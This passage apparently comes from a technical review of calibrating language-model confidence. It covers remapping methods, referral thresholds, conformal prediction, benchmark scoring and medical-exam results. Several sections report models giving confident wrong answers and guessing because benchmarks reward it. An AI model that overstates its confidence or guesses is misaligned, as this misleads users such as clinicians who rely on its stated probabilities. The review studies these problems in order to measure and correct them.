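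The plan was to train only on questions for which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. This failed. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy on new trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The pre-registered rules required stopping after that result.

The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The model had got all ten answers right on 963 questions and all ten wrong on 729, with few in between. Most of the 1,107 questions left after filtering had a target of 95%, so the model could fit them well by always writing "95%".

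Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions as a control, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each question to its own target. This second attempt was not part of the registered plan, and Cacioli treats it as exploratory.

The trained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the first group and 77% of the second, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Its confidence could roughly flag answers likely to be wrong, but the percentages themselves were not usable. The model was also less accurate than before, at 49.7%. A probe could have distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, without changing the answers.

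Cacioli describes this as distilling self-consistency, or agreement among samples, into stated confidence. But the targets count correct answers, which requires an answer key. If all ten answers agree on the same mistake, the target is still 5%. The training can therefore teach the model to doubt some of the errors it makes every time, which sampling alone can't detect. The answer key also explains why the ten-sample score had an AUROC of 0.999 in this study. A user who doesn't know the answers could not reproduce that result.

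## Correcting confidence scores and deciding when to answer

A developer can correct a model's confidence scores without retraining the model. Cacioli's fine-tuned model assigned 5% confidence to answers that were right 22% of the time and 95% to answers that were right 77% of the time. A program could replace 5% with 22% and 95% with 77%. This method, called recalibration, requires a set of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. It makes the percentages usable, but the developer still has to decide how high the confidence should be before the model answers on its own.

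### Three ways to remap confidence

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the marked answers. The overconfident model from the discussion of OpenAI's plots gave its choice 94% and each of the other three options 2%, but its choice was right only 70% of the time. With $T = 2$, the formula takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The choice then gets 70% and each of the others gets 10%, which matches how often each is correct. The most probable option stays the most probable, so the model's answers don't change.

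Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the original score, which could be the log-odds of a stated confidence $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Setting $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$ turns this into temperature scaling of a single confidence value, so the main difference is $b$. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature can move a confidence towards 50% but never past it. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 13% of the time, no temperature can correct the confidence, but Platt scaling can with $a = 1$ and $b = -3.3$.

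Isotonic regression finds the remapping that best fits the marked answers, without assuming a particular curve. Its only constraint is that a higher original confidence never gets a lower new one. Suppose a model gives 20 answers at each of four confidence levels.

| Original confidence | Share correct | New confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 55% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 52.5% |
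| 90% | 75% | 75% |

Isotonic regression doesn't let the corrected score fall as the model's confidence rises. Here, the answers at 80% confidence were right less often than those at 70%, so the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined accuracy. Because it can fit any pattern that never decreases, isotonic regression is more likely than the other methods to fit chance patterns when there are few marked answers.

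### Why the ranking barely changes

Platt scaling with a positive $a$ keeps every answer in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged.

The other two methods can change the ranking slightly. Isotonic regression creates ties, as it did between 70% and 80% above. Temperature scaling can reorder answers to questions with more than two options. If a model gives its choice 72% and splits the rest equally among three other options, $T = 2$ lowers the choice to 48%. If it gives its choice on another question 60% and one other option 40%, the same temperature lowers that choice to 55%, so the second answer now ranks above the first.

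A developer has to add information to improve discrimination substantially. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question but is right on 95% of geography questions and 60% of chemistry questions. A remapping that uses the subject as well as the stated confidence can correct the scores to 95% for geography and 60% for chemistry, whereas a single remapping for all questions would give both subjects the same score.

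### A calibration error that almost disappeared

Social scientists increasingly have language models rate texts for qualities such as politeness or emotion. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tested how far researchers can trust the models' confidence in those ratings. In one dataset, GPT-5-mini rated how calm or excited a text makes readers feel, from 0 to 100. A rating counted as correct if it was within a set distance of the human rating, and the model also stated the probability that its rating was correct.

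The researchers fitted each remapping on a dedicated set of 1,000 examples.

| Remapping of GPT-5-mini's stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.668 | 0.576 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.372 | 0.251 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.107 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.017 | 0.119 |

Judged by ECE alone, Platt scaling and isotonic regression nearly solved the problem. Wang and colleagues do not report AUROC, but the other figures show roughly how much discrimination there was. A confidence of 50% on every answer always has a Brier score of 0.25, so temperature scaling seems to have pushed nearly every confidence to about 50%. An ECE of 0.372 then implies that about 13% of the ratings were correct. (An accuracy of 87% would fit too, but only if GPT-5-mini's original confidence had averaged about 20%, which is very unlikely.)

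Assigning every text a confidence of 13% would give a Brier score of about 0.11. Platt scaling scored 0.107 and isotonic regression 0.119, so the corrected confidence was hardly more informative than that constant. A researcher could not have used it to pick out the reliable ratings. The ratings themselves were informative, since their rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.455.

Wang and colleagues call this "resolution collapse" and say that Platt scaling and similar methods destroy the model's ability to discriminate. They prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking. But Platt scaling normally preserves the ranking too, and its Brier scores were much better, averaging 0.157 for GPT-5-mini over nine datasets, compared with 0.249 for temperature scaling. The remapped confidences probably clustered near one value because the original ones were only weakly related to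 whether the ratings were correct.

A remapping also works only on data similar to what it was fitted on. On a set of texts rated for offensiveness, GPT-5-mini's uncorrected stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.077. A remapping that turns 80% into 13% would almost certainly have made the calibration much worse.

The paper's remedy is to train a smaller model, BERT, on the language model's ratings and confidence. Averaged over the nine datasets, this lowered ECE from 0.403 for GPT-5-nano to 0.228 for BERT. Platt scaling lowered GPT-5-nano's ECE to 0.023, but it needed human ratings for every dataset, which training BERT did not.

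### Using the base model instead of marked answers

Marked answers can be expensive, especially if doctors have to do the marking. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model as the reference instead, which requires questions but no marked answers. Base models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so a developer can choose the temperature that makes the post-trained model's confidence resemble the base model's.

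The two models sometimes choose different answers. If the post-trained model picks B and the base model gave B only 10%, copying that 10% would make the post-trained model underconfident whenever it had learned something useful. An earlier method, DACA, therefore uses only questions on which the two models agree.

The new method, Dual-Align, uses the others as well. It converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the four letters, showing how each model's preference develops. Where the final answers differ, the two models' preferences are nearly the same in the early layers and then diverge sharply at one layer. From that layer on, Dual-Align measures how evenly the model's support for its answer is spread over the remaining layers, and seeks a temperature that brings this measure close to the base model's. It combines both kinds of matching, giving the second more weight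 on questions where the divergence is sharper. The result is a single temperature, so applying it afterwards takes almost no extra computation and doesn't require the base model.

The table gives the ECE on MMLU and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last column shows results for ordinary temperature scaling with marked answers.

| Model and test | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | With marked answers |
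| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-27B, MMLU | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MedMCQA | 0.269 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-27B, MedMCQA | 0.371 | 0.269 | 0.129 | 0.069 |

Dual-Align did about as well as correction using marked answers in three of the six tests. Its worst result was with Gemma on medical questions, where an error of 13 percentage points remained.

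Searching for the splitting layer may be unnecessary. In a separate comparison on Llama, starting at a fixed point three quarters of the way through the network gave an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.024 for searching. Both figures varied by about 0.005 between runs, and the full method had scored 0.029 in the main test.

The approach also assumes that post-training leaves accuracy unchanged, which a developer can't check without an answer key. The base model's confidence reflects its own accuracy, so if post-training raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, copying that confidence leaves the new model 10 points underconfident. The method also reads every layer of both models, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models whose base versions are also available.

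### When to refer a question to a person

Suppose a wrong answer costs $E$, a correct answer costs nothing, and passing the question to a person costs $R$. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, letting it answer costs $(1-p)E$ on average. That is cheaper than a referral only if

$$(1-p)E < R, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

If referring a question to a person carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 20, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 95%. This assumes that the person always gets the answer right. If the person is wrong 3% of the time, the expected penalty for a referral is $1 + 0.03 \times 20 = 1.6$, and the threshold drops to 92%.

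The rule depends on accurate confidence scores. If answers marked 95% or higher are right only 75% of the time, each one costs $0.25 \times 20 = 5$ on average, five times as much as a referral, so sending every question to a person would be cheaper than using the model.

Recalibration would prevent that loss, but it would not by itself make the model useful. If the model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and its corrected confidence is always 75%, the rule refers all 100 questions, at a cost of 100. A model with the same accuracy but better discrimination might give 98% confidence to half of its answers and 52% to the other half, and be right that often in each group. It would answer the first 50 questions at an expected cost of 20 and refer the others at a cost of 50. The total is 70, compared with 100 for referring everything and 500 for answering everything.

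Researchers call this selective prediction, and they usually show it as a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. A developer with enough marked answers can choose the cut-off directly from the curve by calculating the total penalty at each point, so the confidence scores don't have to be calibrated. Calibration matters when the penalties change from case to case. A wrong answer about a cough sweet may carry a penalty of 2 and one about a blood thinner 200, and the rule can only turn those penalties into thresholds if answers given 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

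Checking a strict threshold takes many marked answers. If 100 answers above the cut-off include 5 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. At 11%, answers would cost 2.2 each on average, more than twice as much as a referral.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which discarding low-confidence labels moved an estimate further from the one based on human labels. They had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from US Federal Reserve minutes by whether each favoured tighter or looser monetary policy, then estimated how strongly this stance was related to changes in consumer prices. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's. Keeping only sentences with a stated confidence above 90, which was meant to remove bad labels, lowered the slope to 0.026. The researchers attribute this to miscalibration, but the filter may instead have changed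 the mix of sentences, which could happen even with well-calibrated confidence.

### Conformal prediction

A system that isn't sure of one answer can give a short list instead. Conformal prediction builds the list so that it contains the correct answer at a chosen rate, say 90%. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, say 99 of them.
2. Give each question a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option. A high score means that the correct answer surprised the model.
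3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, called $\hat{q}$. In general, with $n$ questions and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, take the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new question, list every option whose probability is at least $1 - \hat{q}$.

If $\hat{q}$ is 0.85, the list includes every option with a probability of 15% or more. If the options have probabilities of 62%, 23%, 9% and 6%, the list contains the first two. If one option has 97%, the list contains only that option, and if the probabilities are 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%, it contains all four.

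The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct option is on the list.

This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated. The 90% guarantee still holds for a poor model, but the lists are longer. The model that gives 94% to its choice and 2% to each other option, and is right 70% of the time, has a score of 0.06 on 70% of questions and 0.98 on the rest. The 90th score is then almost certain to be 0.98, so every option with at least 2% qualifies. Every list therefore contains all four options, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the lists useless.

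The 90% is also an average over all questions. If five sixths of patients have common conditions and the list is right for 98% of them, it can be right for only half of the patients with rare conditions and still reach 90% overall. A developer can fit a separate $\hat{q}$ for each group, but this requires marked answers for every group, and rare conditions have the fewest.

A list with a single option may be right less than 90% of the time. Suppose 60 of 100 lists contain one option, the other 40 contain all four, and 90 of the 100 include the correct answer. The 40 lists with all four options always include it, so the ten misses are all among the single-option lists, which are right only 83% of the time. A hospital that let the model act alone whenever the list had one option would be relying on the accuracy of single-option lists, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

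The guarantee also fails if the new scores don't come from the same source as the 100 used to fit $\hat{q}$. This happens if a hospital fits $\hat{q}$ on exam questions and then applies it to real patients, or if the supplier updates the model after $\hat{q}$ is fitted.

Free-text answers add another problem, because there is no fixed list of options. A developer can sample several answers and choose among those. But if the samples include a correct answer for only 80% of questions, no selection from them can include one for 90% of questions.

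### Tests that reward guessing

A confidence threshold does little if training has taught the model to answer even when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer.

Some guesses are bound to be wrong, because no pattern in the training data connects a person's name to a birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

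OpenAI's summary of the work, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting even 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

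Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to make such a deduction, because they doubt that a few specialised hallucination tests can outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points and declining scores 0, an answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)k$ on average. This is positive when $p > k/(1+k)$, so a test that wants answers only above a threshold $t$ should set

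$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 19 for 95%. An example instruction in a summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* sets a threshold of 75% but deducts only 2 points, which makes answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. Older versions of the SAT, the American university admission test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer on questions with five options. That corresponds to a threshold of 20%, so blind guessing gained nothing on average, but guessing still paid off for anyone who could rule out one option.

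One objection is that any fixed penalty for errors applies equally to every user, although a novelist and a pharmacist need different thresholds. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., *Nature*, 2026) responds with "open rubrics", which state the penalty in the question. A good model should guess when errors carry no penalty and decline more often as the penalty rises, and a benchmark can test this at several penalties.

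Testing at many penalties also addresses the complaint that declining shows only which side of one threshold a model's confidence is on. Multiplying every score by $1-t$ means a correct answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. A model with confidence $q$ that follows the rule answers whenever $t$ is below $q$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns $q - q^2/2$ if correct and $-q^2/2$ if wrong. This is exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train models to state their confidence, so a benchmark with enough different penalties measures the same thing as a proper scoring rule.

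A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to decline questions but doesn't help it identify which ones it should decline. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA results would score −4 and o4-mini's −51, while a program that declined every question would score 0. Neither model had been told about a penalty, and both might have scored better if they had. Developers could improve a bad score by making their models decline more often, so a benchmark should publish the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers alongside the total score.

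Changing the benchmarks would also leave in place the preference for confident replies that Leng and colleagues found in reward models.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) finds that the vast majority of benchmarks still mark answers only as right or wrong. SimpleQA counts declined questions separately, so readers can apply their own penalty for wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for each correct answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining. Under this scoring, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, whereas the referral example above would need a penalty of 19 points for each wrong answer.

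## How reliable the confidence is on medical questions

A rule that refers doubtful questions to a doctor helps patients only if the model's confidence drops when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly with exam questions. Some recent models do fairly well on ordinary ones, but they do much worse on questions that have no right answer. The little evidence from real patient records comes from older models.

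### What a clinician needs from a confidence estimate

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and suggests pneumonia. A doctor who double-checks only low-confidence answers needs good discrimination, while one who weighs the chance of pneumonia against the risks of treatment needs good calibration. Calibration matters most near the point where the decision changes. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics at 30% or more would do so whether the model stated 80% or 95%, but stating 40% instead of 20% would change the treatment.

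A model's confidence should also be lower when the notes lack the finding that would settle the diagnosis. Exam questions rarely test this, because the examiner supplies the facts that matter and puts the correct answer among the options. Real patients give incomplete histories, their test results conflict, and new results arrive after the first diagnosis. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a test of several models on 29 short cases. The models did well at naming the final diagnosis but poorly at listing a broad range of possible diagnoses and keeping them open. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* also contrasts models' high exam scores with their weak recommendations for real emergency-room patients.

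Removing the answer options from a question can be enough to make a model's confidence poorly calibrated. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, cite results for OpenAI's o1 on DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult published cases. The model chose the right diagnosis from four options in 61.9% of cases, but produced it without the options in only 31.1%. A constant confidence of 62% would have matched its accuracy almost exactly with the options and been 31 points too high without them.

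### Results from GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Most published studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. The broadest of them, *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025), tested 48 models on the 300 questions of a 2022 self-assessment exam for gastroenterologists. The exam was behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have trained on it. Each model rated its confidence out of 10, and the researchers treated a rating of 9 as 90%.

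The table shows six of the better models. The constant-confidence column gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 81.6% | 0.100 | 0.157 | 0.150 | 0.576 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 0.122 | 0.207 | 0.192 | 0.600 |
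| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.192 | 0.604 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.4% | 0.150 | 0.229 | 0.209 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 0.237 | 0.278 | 0.223 | 0.605 |
| o1-mini | 66.3% | 0.257 | 0.278 | 0.223 | 0.626 |

Naderi and colleagues compare the models' Brier scores with 0.25, the score for always stating 50% confidence. Five sets of results beat it, but that is easy for a model that answers three quarters of the questions correctly. Every model they list would have scored better by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy, so the best Brier scores came from answering more gastroenterology questions correctly. The highest AUROC was 0.626. In the six models the researchers examined more closely, confidence stayed about the same as the questions got harder, while accuracy fell.

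Some of the poor calibration may come from the rating scale, since a model that writes "9 out of 10" has not clearly claimed a 90% chance of being right. But the scale can't explain the low AUROCs, which depend only on the order of the ratings. Missing ratings are another weakness. One version of GPT-3.5 gave no rating for 284 of the 300 questions, according to the supplement to *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence*, an expanded version of the work by Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues.

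Token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers to exam questions much better than stated confidence did. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, and token probabilities did better for all nine. For GPT-4o, the probability of the answer letter had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence.

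The difference matters in practice. GPT-4o was wrong on 11% of the questions, or 110 in every 1,000. With the best cut-off for stated confidence, 29 of those errors would pass without a check, and a person would have to review 384 answers. With the best cut-off for token probability, 14 errors would pass and the person would review 283. (The researchers chose both cut-offs on the questions they tested, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results on new ones.)

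This method has become harder to use with commercial models. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho got only incomplete token probabilities for GPT-6 Sol, and other researchers could not get any for GPT-5.

Bentegeac and colleagues found the same pattern on Chinese and French exams, though the token probabilities of two small models did little better than chance on the exam from mainland China, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.59. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o got 71 of 237 questions wrong on another Chinese exam and stated a confidence of 8 or more out of 10 on 67 of those. Only five answers had lower ratings, so checking just those would have caught four of the 71 errors. *Performance of Plug-In Augmented ChatGPT and Its Ability to Quantify Uncertainty* likewise found GPT models markedly overconfident on the German medical board exam.

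Stated confidence was no more reliable on X-rays. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested three models on detecting fractures in children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated 90% confidence for 99.4% of the images. GPT-4o's average confidence was 56% when it was right and 65% when it was wrong. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested models on written radiology reports and found almost no correlation between confidence and accuracy (at most 0.124). In one case, when the prompt included the patient's age and medical history, a model reported a rib fracture that the radiologist's report did not confirm.

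Researchers have also compared all three kinds of confidence without answer options. In 2024, a team gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models about 700 open-ended patient cases, some adapted from licensing questions and others from published case reports or hospital experience. Doctors marked the answers. Agreement among 15 samples usually did best, and the method of measuring agreement made a difference:

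- When a program compared numerical representations of the answers, AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.79. Nearly all the scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, though, so nobody could read them as probabilities without a remapping.
- When GPT-4 counted how many answers matched, AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.74, and the calibration was better.

Nearly all the methods were better at detecting wrong diagnoses than wrong treatments. GPT-4's best AUROC was 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment. One possible reason is that several treatments can be reasonable for the same patient, so a model may vary its answer without being wrong.

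### Newer models on exam questions

Stated confidence has become much more accurate since then on ordinary exam questions. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. GPT-4o was right 78.4% of the time with an average confidence of 90.9%. GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time with an average confidence of 80.9%, so it was slightly underconfident.

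GPT-5 also made far fewer confident errors. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-4o made 216 errors and gave 180 of them a confidence of at least 80%. GPT-5 made 172 errors and gave only 34 of them that much confidence. GPT-5 made only about a fifth fewer errors overall, so most of the drop in confident errors came from better confidence estimates rather than more accurate answers.

Two studies evaluated later models on MetaMedQA, which Griot and colleagues designed to test whether models recognise the limits of their medical knowledge. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it adds unanswerable, ambiguous and fictional questions to a set of US licensing questions. It also adds two options, "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer", to the usual four.

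*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on MetaMedQA. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, DiagnosisArena and PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers a question with yes, no or maybe. The table gives their results for stated confidence, with GPT-6 Sol at its default reasoning setting.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
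| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, MetaMedQA | 84.9% | 91.2% | 0.062 | 0.819 |
| GPT-6 Sol, MetaMedQA | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.146 | 0.801 |
| GPT-6 Sol, PubMedQA | 78.2% | 92.3% | 0.141 | 0.732 |
| GPT-6 Sol, DiagnosisArena | 82.4% | 90.8% | 0.084 | 0.768 |

These AUROCs are far above the 0.6 that Naderi and colleagues found for the best models of 2024, although the questions are different. GPT-5.5's Brier score of 0.112 is also better than the 0.128 it would have scored by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. None of those earlier models did better than its own equivalent score.

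GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5 but had more than twice the calibration error on the same test. Different prompts may explain this. In the GPT-5.5 study, the model had to give an answer, its confidence and a judgement of whether it needed more information. In the GPT-6 Sol study, the model had to give an answer and a probability for every option, with no hint that information might be missing. Turning off GPT-6 Sol's reasoning barely changed its calibration on MetaMedQA, so longer reasoning was not the cause.

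Both studies are preprints, and Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each test once. They also disclose using AI models extensively for the analysis and writing, and they call their findings preliminary.

### How many errors pass a 90% threshold

A hospital that wanted to use GPT-6 Sol might accept any answer with a stated probability of at least 90% and refer the rest to a doctor. The published MetaMedQA results are detailed enough to show what would happen. The model got 237 of the 1,373 questions wrong, and it gave 180 of those wrong answers a probability of at least 90%. The number of errors that pass unflagged per 1,000 questions is therefore

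$$\frac{180}{1373} \times 1000 \approx 131$$

The hospital would accept 932 of every 1,000 answers and refer the other 68 to a doctor. About 42 of the referred answers would be wrong, so the doctor's review would be worthwhile, but those 42 would be only a quarter of the model's errors.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other tests. It includes Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options. The company trained it to make those probabilities match how often it is right. All figures are per 1,000 questions.

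| Model and test | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Answers referred | Errors referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, MetaMedQA | 932 | 131 | 68 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Sol, PubMedQA | 742 | 104 | 258 | 114 |
| GPT-6 Sol, DiagnosisArena | 711 | 63 | 289 | 113 |
| Jev, MetaMedQA | 529 | 35 | 471 | 217 |
| Jev, DiagnosisArena | 173 | 42 | 827 | 360 |

Jev seems much safer than GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA mainly because it refers almost half the questions, so fewer errors get through. If the hospital raised GPT-6 Sol's threshold until it accepted a similar share, 528 answers in every 1,000, about 31 errors would pass. Jev was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.063 compared with 0.146, but GPT-6 Sol answered more questions correctly and ranked its answers by confidence well enough to make up for its overconfidence.

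Even the stricter threshold might not be worth using. If one error is as bad as 20 referrals, as in the earlier example, then accepting those 528 answers and referring the other 472 is as bad as about 1,090 referrals, which is worse than referring all 1,000 questions.

On DiagnosisArena, Jev was wrong about a quarter of the time even when it gave its answer a probability of 90% or more, so no confidence threshold would make its answers reliable.

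### Questions with no right answer

The figure of 131 errors depends heavily on the unusual mix of questions in MetaMedQA. Of its 1,373 questions, 1,096 have a correct answer among the four ordinary options, and GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of those right, missing about 59. It made about 30 more errors on the 115 questions where "None of the above" was correct, and about 148 on the 162 where it should have chosen "I don't know or cannot answer".

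GPT-6 Sol made 59 errors on ordinary questions, so at least 121 of its 180 confident errors came from the other two groups. Its overconfidence on this test came mostly from failing to detect that none of the usual options was right.

The model chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the questions that called for it. A hundred of these questions are about an organ that does not exist, which doctors would not ask about. Others refer to pictures or other material that the model never received, which could easily happen in a hospital.

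The wording of the prompt greatly affects how often a model recognises that a question is unanswerable. Griot and colleagues, as quoted by Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, reported that GPT-4o recognised 3.7% of unanswerable questions with a plain prompt and 44% to 52% with prompts that warned it about them. GPT-5.5 recognised 56%, though it was asked to say whether it needed more information, which may have helped in the same way. A hospital could put a warning in every prompt, but on these figures the model would still answer about half the unanswerable questions. The hospital would also need to check how often the warning made the model decline questions it could have answered correctly.

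Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested missing answers in another way, by replacing the correct option in each of their 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option for 38% of the questions and GPT-5 for only 19%, so the newer model appears to be worse.

GPT-5 chose more wrong options than GPT-4o, but its confidence was more often low when it was wrong. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-5 chose 808 wrong options, 186 of them with high confidence. GPT-4o chose 618, 428 of them with high confidence. A doctor who reviewed every answer below the high-confidence cut-off would have missed far fewer of GPT-5's errors than of GPT-4o's.

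The test may also be unfair to both models, because removing the correct option does not remove any information about the patient. A model that identified the right diagnosis but did not find it among the options could reasonably reject the statement that the information was insufficient. "None of the above" would have been a better replacement, and GPT-6 Sol chose that option for 74% of the MetaMedQA questions that called for it.

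In a separate experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the questions intact and added notes such as a warning that some clinical details might be missing. Confidence barely changed, and they conclude that the models failed to account for the uncertainty, but their figures support a more favorable interpretation. The notes were false, because no details were missing. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and a model should not lower its confidence when its chance of being right hasn't changed.

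Conflicting information is harder to study, since someone has to decide what the right answer is. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) used cases in which signs of Alzheimer's disease competed with signs of depression. In most versions of the cases, the model was always right and stated 75% to 85% confidence. In the version with moderate signs of Alzheimer's and conflicting information, it was right in only four of nine trials, but its average confidence was 73%. Nine trials are too few for a reliable error rate, but they illustrate how a model can be cautious on average and still overconfident on the cases where a doctor would most want help.

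PubMedQA has more examples of inconclusive evidence. Experts decided that the right answer to 55 of its 500 questions was "maybe". GPT-6 Sol gave that answer for only about a quarter of those 55.

### Probabilities from patient records

Doctors often need the probability that a patient has a particular disease, rather than the probability that a model's answer is correct. They start with a pre-test probability, based on the patient's symptoms and history, and update it when a test result arrives. In odds, where a probability of 20% is 0.2/0.8 or 0.25, the rule for a positive result is

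$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}$$

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. For a negative result, the multiplier is $(1 - \text{sensitivity})/\text{specificity}$.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, point out that a 20% probability of pneumonia means something very different to a clinician from a 90% probability. The difference also affects what a doctor should conclude from the next test. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity comes back negative. By Bayes' theorem, a pre-test probability of 20% falls to 3%, but one of 90% falls only to 53%. If a model stated 90% when the true figure was 20%, a doctor who did the arithmetic correctly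 would still think the patient more likely than not had pneumonia, when the chance was only 3%.

Gao and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B on the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. They turned vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments into text and asked the models how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or congestive heart failure. Expert physicians had already reviewed the charts to establish the right answers.

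The models' probabilities distinguished patients with the disease from patients without it about as well as chance. AUROC here measures how often a patient with the disease got a higher probability than a patient without it, and random guessing would score 0.50. The average was 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.51 for stated ones.

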